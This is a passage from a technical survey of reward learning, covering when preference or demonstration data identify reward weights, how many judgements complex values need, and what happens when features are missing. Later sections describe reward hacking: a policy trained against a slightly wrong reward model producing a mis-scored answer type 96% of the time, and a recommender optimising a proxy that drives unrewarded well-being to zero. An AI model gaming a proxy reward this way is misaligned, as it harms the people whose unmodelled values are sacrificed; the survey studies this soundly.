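*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), gives a condition for identifying the weights that also works in a single environment. The average misfit between a model and the demonstrations can be drawn as a surface above the space of possible weights. If the surface curves upwards in every direction, it has a single lowest point, and the data identify all the weights. If it is flat in some direction, moving the weights that way doesn't change the predicted behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the flat directions are the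 same everywhere on the surface, so a learner can find them without knowing the true weights. The learner can then treat weights that differ only along flat directions as equivalent and estimate the weights in the remaining directions.

For comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, a short calculation gives the curvature. In a direction u through the space of weights, it is the average over all comparisons of

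p(1 − p) × (u · (f(x) − f(y)))²

where p is the predicted probability of choosing x, and f(x) − f(y) lists the differences between the two options on each feature. This average is zero only if moving the weights along u leaves the reward difference unchanged in every comparison. Whether the data identify the weights therefore depends on how the features vary within the pairs, not on how many pairs there are.

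A large vocabulary can easily leave flat directions. For strategic games such as rangers against poachers, Bergerault and colleagues show that the number of weights that can be identified from watching one fixed pair of strategies is at most the number of available actions minus one. Ten poaching sites give ten probabilities that add up to 1, so only nine are independent. The weights for the vocabulary with an indicator for each of the 100 combinations of route and site can't be identified this way. Bergerault and colleagues therefore aim for a reward that predicts approximately the right responses to every strategy, even if its weights are wrong.

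### Preferring simple rewards

When many rewards fit the observed choices, a learner can pick the simplest. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do this for rewards that change over time, which are especially ambiguous because the reward can differ at each time step. Their simulated agent, on a five-by-five grid, might explore at first, then get thirsty and head for water, and finally go home.

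Shehab and colleagues' first method looks for a reward that changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour. They proved that this finds the minimum number of changes. Given the agent's exact policy, the method recovered all five changes in each of ten trials. When the policy was estimated from 1 million recorded runs, it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 runs it found about one, so less data produced a reward that was too simple.

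The second method doesn't require the features to be specified in advance. It puts the rewards for each time step in a column of a matrix and looks for a matrix of low rank, so that a few shared features can produce every column. In the test, it found two features that matched the locations of home and water after the researchers aligned them with the true ones. The alignment was needed because other pairs of features can produce the same rewards. On two altered grids, the learned reward produced nearly optimal behaviour.

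These methods choose between rewards that fit the data equally well, relying entirely on the assumption that the true reward is simple. If a person's priorities changed twice and then changed back, but one constant reward could also explain what they did, the first method would fail to detect the changes no matter how much data it had.

### Why linear features aren't always enough

Another approach is to describe the whole set of rewards that fit the observed choices instead of picking one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that this can be infeasible in large environments, even if both the reward and the dynamics are linear in known features.

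A commuting example illustrates the idea of their proof. Suppose a person who always acts optimally chooses between the train and the bus in each of 1,000 cities, and the only feature is 1 for the train and 0 for the bus. If they take the train everywhere, every weight from 0 to 1 fits (the upper limit is a convention). If they take the bus in just one city, only a weight of 0 fits, because an optimal chooser who takes both must be indifferent between them. A learner who has seen them take the train in 999 cities still doesn't know which of these two sets of weights is correct. In general, the learner needs at least one observation per state (here, per city), which is impossible when there are millions of states.

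The features describe the reward and the environment, but they don't constrain how an indifferent person chooses. Rolland and colleagues, like Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, avoid this problem by assuming noisy choice. Under that assumption, a given weight produces the same probability of taking the train in every city, so a single bus ride is only weak evidence about that weight.

Lazzati and colleagues propose grading each reward by how much the person's behaviour would lose under it. With a weight of 1, a person who takes the bus in one city out of 1,000 loses 0.001 on average, so that weight is almost compatible with their behaviour. This makes efficient learning possible again in linear environments, because a reward that is slightly off no longer counts as completely wrong.

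### When stops and hours always go together

Flat directions arise easily in ordinary data. Suppose that in every pair of flights the traveller has compared, each extra stop came with exactly two extra hours, as with flights A and B, where A has one more stop and takes two hours longer. Statisticians would call stops and hours collinear in this data.

The traveller's true weights are −0.5 per hour and −2 per stop, so an extra stop and its two hours lower the reward by 3. Weights of −1.5 and 0 also lower it by 3, as does any pair in which twice the duration weight plus the stop weight equals −3. All these pairs give the same probability for every choice in the data, so collecting more choices of this kind would not distinguish them.

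An 8-hour non-stop flight and a 6-hour flight with one stop, at the same price, break the pattern:

| Weights on duration and stops | Non-stop, 8 hours | One stop, 6 hours | Probability of choosing non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −2 (true) | −4 | −5 | 73% |
| −1.5 and 0 | −12 | −9 | 5% |
| −1.2 and −0.6 | −9.6 | −7.8 | 14% |

A vocabulary with price and duration but not stops gives a single answer, a duration weight of −1.5. It fits all the recorded choices perfectly and passes the curvature test, since no flat direction remains. Leaving out stops makes the weights identifiable, but it also rules out the true weights. As a result, the fitted model predicts with 95% confidence that the traveller will take the flight with a stop, when they usually prefer the other one.

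With both features, the learner can detect the problem before making a mistake, because the curvature is zero in the direction that makes the duration weight more negative by 1 and the stop weight less negative by 2. The learner then knows to ask about a choice in which the longer flight has fewer stops. The traveller is about 15 times as likely to pick the non-stop flight under the true weights as under a duration weight of −1.5 and a stop weight of 0. If the traveller picks the non-stop flight in 73% of similar choices, only a duration weight of −0.5 and a stop weight of −2 remain.

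A learner with the larger vocabulary can still miss that the choices don't determine the weights. A standard fitting procedure that starts with all weights at zero would end at −1.2 and −0.6, the third row of the table, because it never moves along the flat direction. It would report only those weights, without a warning, and would also be wrong about the non-stop flight. To benefit from the extra feature, the learner has to check the curvature or fit the model from several starting points and see whether the results differ.

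The ambiguity is harmless if every future choice follows the same pattern. Rolland and colleagues found this in a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. The agent couldn't affect the wind, so no number of demonstrators could identify the reward. But after four demonstrators had acted under different winds, any reward that fitted all of them also produced optimal behaviour under other winds. In the flight example, an assistant that only offers flights with two hours per stop could use any weights that fit the observed choices. Once it searches more widely and finds long non-stop flights, the choice of weights will matter.

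### Values and planning mistakes

All these results assume that the learner knows how a person turns a reward into choices, for example optimally or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the process, including the person's biases, that turns R into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R).

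For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, even if we watch the person in more environments. A program that acts on this evidence can't avoid the problem by being cautious, because whatever it does, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as it could in the worst case.

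The natural response is that a planner which ignores its reward is a silly explanation, and that a learner should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They found several absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
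- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

A preference for simplicity tends to favour absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation contains more because it separates what the person wants from their mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to quantify this bias and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

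That last step is a conjecture, supported by arguments about how complicated human biases are. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and the argument needs a "reasonable" one. Another of their results, which doesn't rely on the conjecture, is that reversing both parts of the sensible explanation produces one that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. In the reversed explanation, the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it.

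In the flight model, two opposite sets of weights can give exactly the same probability for every possible choice. This happens when the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the difference in rewards by a number β, which represents how reliably the traveller picks the better flight. With β = 1 and weights of −1, −0.5 and −2, the traveller likes cheap, short, direct flights and usually finds them. With β = −1 and weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, the traveller likes expensive, slow flights with many stops and usually fails to book them.

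### What a feature vocabulary can and can't fix

Fixed weights on price, duration and stops generally can't produce the absurd explanation that assigns a reward of 1 to whichever flight the traveller chooses from each list. But the weights can always be set to zero or reversed, so restricting the rewards doesn't help while the planner remains unrestricted.

Named features make it easy to state the missing assumption. The reversed explanation flips the sign of every weight, so knowing the sign of one weight is enough to rule it out. Few people would dispute that travellers prefer to pay less for the same flight. If the weight on price is negative, β must be positive, and the choices then determine the signs of the other weights. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a person's values or as a mistake, and observing behaviour cannot establish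 them.

Knowing the sign of one weight isn't enough to identify subtler mistakes. A traveller who values saving an hour at $50 makes the same choices as one who values it at $100 but notices only half of any difference in duration. Their choices reveal only the product of attention and weight. A booking assistant should treat these travellers differently, because the second would be better off with a faster flight than the ones they book. Showing durations in large type might change only the second traveller's choices. Even then, inferring what the travellers value requires assuming that people's choices are closer to their values when information is clearly displayed.

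In practice, researchers make progress by assuming a specific form for the planner. Most often, they assume good choices with random noise, which rules out reversed values but leads them to interpret repeated mistakes as preferences. In a more detailed approach, they specify the likely flaws and estimate them together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, estimating how much less a model weighs distant consequences, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how closely its choices follow the calculated values. The last estimate also reflects every departure from good choices that the other two don't cover.

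Modelling people's biases can improve reward inference when the model of those biases is right. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier findings that learners infer rewards better when they account for people's systematic irrationality than when they assume perfect rationality. It also notes that the right correction can differ between answers, because discounting every judgement made in a situation prone to bias would discard the judgements of people who avoided the bias.

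People infer each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or an obvious mistake, and they suggest building a small set of these assumptions into the learner. One way to find them is to ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, but their answers can change. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

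## How many judgements a decomposition saves or costs

If a traveller could say exactly how much better one flight is than another, each answer would be a linear equation, and three well-chosen comparisons among four flights would determine their weights on price, duration and stops. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that, with p features, comparisons among p + 1 suitable courses of action are enough in principle. Real datasets should need significantly more, because researchers generally don't know whether the reward is linear in the features or which comparisons to choose.

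Real answers are also less informative, because people usually just pick one of two flights, and some of the picks are mistakes.

### What each feature costs

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, measure the error in the estimated difference in reward between the two options in each compared pair, then square it and average over all pairs. With d features and n comparisons, the best method's error in the hardest case (the minimax rate) is proportional to d/n. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same error.

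This rate follows from a rough calculation. Suppose the features vary independently and every choice is a close call, with a probability near 0.5. If a feature differs by 1 in every pair, each comparison adds about p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the curvature for its weight, so after n comparisons the variance of the estimated weight is about 4/n. An error in this weight affects every predicted difference, so the feature adds about 4/n to the average squared error. If a feature differs by 1 in only one pair in 100, the variance of its estimated weight is about 400/n, but the error affects only those pairs, so the feature also adds about 4/n. With d features, the total is about 4d/n.

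### When only a few features matter

Yao and colleagues give the example of a buyer who chooses a phone by its price, camera and interface and hardly cares about its many other attributes. If only k of the d weights differ from zero, the best achievable error is proportional to k ln(d/k)/n. The logarithm appears because the learner must also find out which features matter.

With 4,096 features, of which 10 matter, the complexity term falls from 4,096 to 10 × log(409.6), or about 60. Ignoring constants, reaching the same error takes about 68 times fewer comparisons. But the constants can be large. In a standardised case that Yao and colleagues describe, their guarantee multiplies the complexity term by about 1,300. Even with only 10 relevant features, guaranteeing an average squared error of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take more than 800,000 comparisons. The true requirement is probably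 much smaller, so the rates are more useful for comparing vocabularies than for estimating how many comparisons to collect.

The method that achieves the sparse rate is also impractical, because it tries every set of k features, and there are more than 10^29 ways to choose 10 features from 4,096. A practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. Yao and colleagues proved that its error shrinks as k log(d)/n, nearly the best possible rate, if the features aren't too strongly correlated in the data. Without that condition, they could guarantee only the square root of this rate, under which halving the error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

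They tested the penalty on reward models built from two small language models. When they trained the whole network on a dataset of 76,300 comparisons, the penalty improved accuracy by 0.9%. When they froze the network and trained only the weights on its 2,048 last-layer features, accuracy improved by at least 3%. The method used about 92 of those features (4.5%) with 800 comparisons, and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200.

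These gains are modest. Whether a reward is sparse depends on which features are used to describe it. A reward that depends only on price has one nonzero weight if price is a feature, but two if the features are the sum and the difference of price and duration. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require each of a network's last-layer features to match one human concern, so those features may not give the sparsest description of a reward.

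### Features that rarely vary in the data

The calculation that gave 4d/n also shows that this measure of error can be small even when a weight is poorly estimated. Suppose a traveller has made 1,000 close choices. If the number of stops differed by one in every pair, the standard error of the weight on stops would be about 0.06. If it differed by one in only ten pairs, the standard error would be about 0.63, which is large for a weight of −2. Both cases add 0.004 to the average squared error. If the number of stops never differed, the weight could have any value without adding to the error.

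In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that standard fitting finds the right weights as data accumulate, but only as measured by the feature differences that occur in the data. They also found cases in which choosing the option with the highest estimated reward gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best achievable, however many comparisons the learner has.

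A booking assistant could fail this way if only one of its thousands of comparisons includes a flight with an overnight stop. Even if that flight is worth 1 less than the alternative, the traveller has a 27% chance of picking it. If they do, the fitting procedure would set the weight on overnight stops as high as allowed, and the assistant would start booking flights that have them. More comparisons between ordinary flights wouldn't correct the mistake.

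Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which scores each option by the lowest reward the data leave plausible. An option that rarely appears in the data then gets a low score until there is more evidence for it. If the data cover the good options well enough, the shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of judgements. They suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model can serve the same purpose.

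The accuracy of the inferred scores also depends on which pairs people compare. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the case in which each item has its own score, as in a lookup table. They treated the items as points in a network, with a line joining each compared pair, and showed that the best achievable error depends on the network's shape. If travellers compare short flights only with short flights and long ones only with long ones, the network has two separate parts, and no number of these comparisons can place both groups on one scale.

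Shared features can partly bridge that gap, because the weights on price and stops apply to both groups. But a feature that marks long flights always has the same value for both flights in a pair, so its weight remains unknown.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) extends the idea to reward models in general. The share of pairs that a model ranks correctly is at least the share with a true reward difference above some threshold, minus a penalty that grows as the threshold falls and as the comparisons become less connected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) treats the size of the reward differences and the connectivity of the comparisons as the two quantities that determine how much data a learner needs.

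A better method of fitting can't make up for poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error of any method that learns from pairs sampled from a fixed language model, and this limit depends on how well the model's samples cover the answers an ideal model would give.

### Do complex values need billions of demonstrations?

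For demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm gets within ε of the expert's total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. The algorithm has to estimate the expert's average total for each feature, and the logarithm accounts for the chance that at least one of the k estimates is far off. The factor k in front arises because the proof measures error as the straight-line distance between two lists of totals. That distance can be √k times the largest single error, and the formula squares this ratio.

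The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* bases its argument against complex values on this formula. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000.

The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it can't show that complex values are unlearnable. A better proof can lower the number without any change in people's values. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found such a proof for a related algorithm. In their setting, the absolute sizes of the weights add up to 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. This removes the factor k in front of the logarithm. They believe the improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

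The post also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. Abbeel and Ng limit the reward per step to 1, so with γ = 0.99 the total can reach 100. An ε of 0.1 is therefore a tolerance of 0.1%, and a tolerance of 10% would be ε = 10.

| Sufficient number of demonstrations | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 0.1 | 110 million | 190 million |
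| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

The figures for Syed and Schapire assume that the learner knows the sign of each weight and that there are no other sources of error. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by less than 2 in their formula, compared with 177 in the original.

Even these numbers are far above what Abbeel and Ng needed in practice. In one experiment, they divided a grid into 64 regions and gave each region its own feature, with γ = 0.99. The formula gives about 1 billion demonstrations for ε = 0.1, but the algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few. It needed even fewer when they specified which regions carried a reward.

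None of this proves that complex values are easy to learn. The algorithm had the right features from the start and only had to match the expert in one environment. An argument that complex values are unlearnable needs a lower bound on the data required. The d/n rate for comparisons is one such bound, and it implies that 1,000 dimensions need 100 times as many comparisons as 10 for the same accuracy. According to the post, if values have about ten dimensions, further comparisons should stop helping much after about 150. At the same ratio, 1,000 dimensions would take about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for one person but not for a group of paid raters.

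### Choosing the questions

Better questions can reduce the number of judgements a learner needs. For example, people can rank several answers at once. OpenAI split such rankings into pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but Zhu and colleagues showed that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives more precise weights.

The learner can save more judgements by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. Once people have settled on the features, the method in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) computes a centre of the region of weights that fit the answers so far. It then constructs two outcomes whose comparison splits the region through that centre, so either answer rules out a large part of it. For n features, an initial region of size R and a tolerance of ε, the number of questions grows as n log(nR/ε).

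With ten features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 69, ignoring constants. Estimating the weights ten times as precisely adds only 23 to it. By contrast, reducing the typical error tenfold with passively collected, noisy comparisons takes 100 times as much data, because the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

Much of this advantage comes from idealised answers. Shi and Knox assume that the reward is linear, that the person always answers consistently with it, and that the learner can invent outcomes with any feature differences. One wrong answer would permanently rule out the true weights.

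People are also likely to make mistakes, because the two options in each question get closer to a tie as the region shrinks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better of two options only 52.5% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.1. Identifying the better option with 95% reliability would take about 1,100 independent answers to the same question. The learner can make the choice easier by exaggerating the differences between the options, but it would eventually have to ask about unrealistic flights.

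Questions with obvious answers also waste judgements. For the same difference in features, a comparison between options whose rewards differ by 5 adds about one-thirtieth as much to the curvature as a comparison between options whose rewards differ by 1.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, allow for noisy judgements. Their method selects the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover least. Unlike their guarantee for passive data, the guarantee for this method doesn't depend on how well an existing dataset covers the good answers.

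One paper tested choosing which comparisons to label, using the 4,096 last-layer features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 6,400 chosen comparisons, the reward model was 70.4% accurate, which the paper describes as comparable to passive learning with about five times as many labels. But randomly chosen comparisons did nearly as well, giving 69.0% accuracy with the same fitting method and 69.5% with the standard one, so most of the efficiency didn't come from the choice of comparisons. Fewer than two comparisons per feature were enough for an accuracy near 70%, probably because pretraining had already made a few useful directions prominent.

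### When the learner has to find the features too

All these counts are for a learner that already knows the features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the learner has to find a single feature. Each outcome is a list of d random numbers, and the reward depends only on a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, which are called the hidden direction. The reward can rise and fall as the sum increases. For example, a traveller might like flights best when some weighted sum of price and duration is middling. The learner gets noisy scores for individual outcomes, which give it more information than comparisons would.

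The learner is a small neural network trained in two stages. The first stage searches for the hidden direction, giving more weight to examples with high scores. Higuchi and colleagues proved that a constant fraction of the network's neurons line up with the direction, as long as the extra weight isn't too strong. If it is too strong, a few misleading examples dominate training before the network has found the direction.

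The number of examples needed to find the hidden direction depends on how clearly it shows in the scores. The generative exponent, p, measures this, and is low when some transformation of the scores reveals a simple pattern along the direction. If p is 1 or 2, a first rough estimate of the direction takes about d examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If p is higher, the number grows as d to the power p − 1. For the polynomial curves in the paper's analysis, p is at most 2, because extreme scores occur only far out along the hidden direction. Getting within ε of perfect alignment takes about d/ε² examples.

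These numbers of judgements are again sufficient, but in general no method can succeed with far fewer than d. A linear reward with d unknown weights is itself a hidden direction, so the d/n rate applies to it.

The number of judgements a feature requires therefore depends heavily on whether it is already in the vocabulary. If the one relevant feature is on a list of 4,096 candidates, the complexity term in the sparse rate is log 4,096, or about 8. If it could be any mixture of 4,096 quantities, the term is 4,096. Decomposing the reward saves judgements mainly when the features come from another source, such as pretraining or the direct teaching that Bobu and colleagues used. It saves little when the learner has to find the features from the same judgements it uses to learn their weights.

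More judgements may not solve one difficulty of learning several objectives at once. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets people answer that two options are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. This answer doesn't depend on the order of the options, so it fits "A is faster and B is safer" as well as the reverse. An explanation halfway between these two, in which A and B are equally fast and equally safe, fits the answer badly.

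The misfit therefore has separate local minima, and a fitting procedure that moves only toward lower misfit can end in the wrong one. The paper proves that every model of such answers has this problem if it meets a few basic requirements. The paper's error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as data accumulate. The method also requires knowing the number of objectives in advance.

### Why a low average error can still give a bad policy

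Higuchi and colleagues show in the second part of their analysis that a learner that has found good features can still produce a bad policy. Training a language model against a learned reward r, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. The highest-scoring answers get the largest multiplier, including those whose scores are too high by mistake.

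Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of an odd type with a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it +1 and correctly scores every other answer 0. The average squared error is only 0.004. With β = 1, the trained model produces the odd type about 0.3% of the time. With β = 0.1, training makes each odd answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rest, so the odd type makes up 96% of the output.

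Higuchi and colleagues give an upper bound on how much true reward such a policy loses. Lowering β lets the policy aim for higher rewards, but it magnifies the errors from imperfect features and limited data. The part due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. A more practical version of the method uses a preliminary reward model to weight the training examples. This makes the bound worse, because errors in that model can concentrate the training on the wrong examples.

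The exact rates assume normally distributed inputs and a single hidden direction. Real text has neither, but the odd-answer example doesn't depend on either assumption. Higuchi and colleagues suggest choosing β according to the available data. With few examples, a developer should keep the penalty stronger than they would with a perfect reward model.

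## What happens when a feature is missing or wrong

A fitting procedure returns a set of weights even when the vocabulary is missing something important to the person. In that case the vocabulary is misspecified, and no weights give the true reward. The procedure returns the weights that come closest to reproducing the person's choices. How misleading those weights are depends on how the missing feature varied with the others.

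### Credit for the missing feature

When a missing feature rises in step with an included one, the included feature gets the credit for both:

fitted weight = true weight + missing feature's weight × its change per unit of the included feature

In the earlier flight data, an extra hour always came with half a stop, so a booking program with no feature for stops fits a duration weight of −0.5 + (−2 × 0.5) = −1.5. The program would therefore pay $150 to save an hour, while the traveller would pay only $50.

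More data of the same kind narrows the program's estimate around the wrong answer. Suppose the weight on price is already known, and every choice is a close call between flights that differ by two hours. The standard error of the duration weight is then about 1/√n after n choices. It falls from 0.1 after 100 choices to 0.01 after 10,000, so the true weight goes from 10 standard errors away from the estimate to 100.

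A missing feature does less damage if it is unrelated to the others. Suppose the traveller's feelings about airlines add 2 to the difference in reward half the time and subtract 2 the other half, and the program has no feature for airlines. If a flight is ahead by 1 on the other features, the traveller picks it 95% of the time when the airline adds 2 and 27% of the time when it subtracts 2. The average is 61%, which the program would fit as a difference of 0.45. All the fitted weights shrink by roughly half, so the exchange rates between features stay about right, but the traveller seems more erratic than they are.

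Apparently erratic behaviour can therefore be a sign that a feature is missing.

### Learning less from corrections that fit badly

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this sign to make a robot arm learn more cautiously. In the main example, a person pushes the arm away from her body while it is carrying a cup. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to the person. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table.

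The standard update causes this mistake:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The weights here represent costs, and α is the step size. Any push that changes a known feature changes that feature's weight, whatever the person meant by the push.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to compare the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table would push it straight down. If she pushed mostly sideways, she probably wanted something else. The formula for how well the push fits is

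β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, and k is the number of directions in which a person can push. In a simplified case with two directions, a push of 1 down and 0.5 sideways gives β = 4. A push of 1 down and 4 sideways gives about 0.06. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows, and it learns less when that probability is low.

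To calibrate this conversion, the researchers recorded 12 people correcting the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then varied which of these features the robot had. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person meant to correct. Corrections aimed at a missing feature still noticeably changed the features the robot had, so a robot using the standard update would have learned from them.

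In a second study, 12 participants corrected the robot as it learned. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method left its path significantly closer to the desired one than the standard update did. The two methods performed about equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still can't learn the right one without a way to represent distance from the person.

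Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended the idea to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The robot estimates the weights and β together, and a low β under every plausible set of weights suggests that the vocabulary is missing something. They acknowledge that the robot may be able to explain an input fairly well even when the person wanted something it can't represent. This becomes more likely as the vocabulary gets more expressive, and the robot then needs many varied inputs to find that no single set of weights fits them all.

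The missing feature for stops is an extreme case, because the wrong duration weight fits every recorded choice and gives no warning.

A poor fit can also have other causes, and an inference can be wrong even when no feature is missing. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, errors about the available options often had no effect on the robot's behaviour, but the worst kind could lead it to infer the opposite of the true reward. Adding features would not fix these errors, because the robot already has the right ones.

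### When leaving something out does harm

A reward with a missing feature may still be safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward is hackable here if it ranks at least one pair of room sets in the opposite order from the true reward.

If the proxy counts only the attic, it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. The owner values the first option at 1 and the second at 2, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order and is hackable.

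If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom, no such reversal is possible. A set's true value is its proxy value, plus 1 if the set includes the kitchen. Proxy values are whole numbers, so a set with a higher proxy value leads by at least 1, and the kitchen can at most bring the other set level. The proxy can give two sets the same value when one is better, but it never gives the worse set a higher value.

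The same reasoning works for a house of any size. If all rooms are equally valuable, a proxy that counts at least one room can safely leave out one other. A proxy that leaves out two rooms is hackable, even if it counts the other 98 in a house of 100, because the two together are worth more than any single room it counts.

Including every feature isn't enough either if the weights are too far off. A proxy that gives each room a weight of 1 is safe when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, even though they are worth 2.5.

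These results assume that the robot picks a set of rooms without randomising. Suppose it can also clean the attic with probability one half and otherwise do nothing. Under the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, this plan is worth 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen is worth 0, while their true values are 0.5 and 1. Allowing random plans therefore makes even this proxy hackable, as Skalse and colleagues' general theorem implies.

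Hackability only means that a harmful change exists. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic has no reason to leave the other rooms dirty if it has unlimited time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when resources are limited. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, each has a minimum level, and the robot's proxy rewards only some of them.

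Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The table shows one possible path, assuming no level can fall below zero.

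| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the starting state has too little revenue and engagement. A developer who stopped partway would conclude that the proxy worked.

The loss in this example is modest because the levels can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which lower minimums make the loss arbitrarily large. Roughly, gains in some attributes must not make up for losses in others indefinitely. If two attributes had a fixed total of 10 and utility were their sum, moving resources between them would never change utility, however low one fell. But if returns diminish, or each further gain in one attribute requires a larger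 cut in the other, gains eventually stop making up for losses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. This would fail if advertisers paid more to appear in a healthy community, because optimizing the proxy would then favor protecting well-being even though the proxy leaves it out. They show that when their assumptions hold, the person can do better by updating the proxy as the world changes.

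### Does every finite list of criteria fail?

Some researchers have concluded that no fixed set of features can be good enough. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey rubrics, lists of written criteria for judging an answer. They cite a theorem that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward is uncorrelated with the rubric's score. They also say that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero, however carefully someone designs it.

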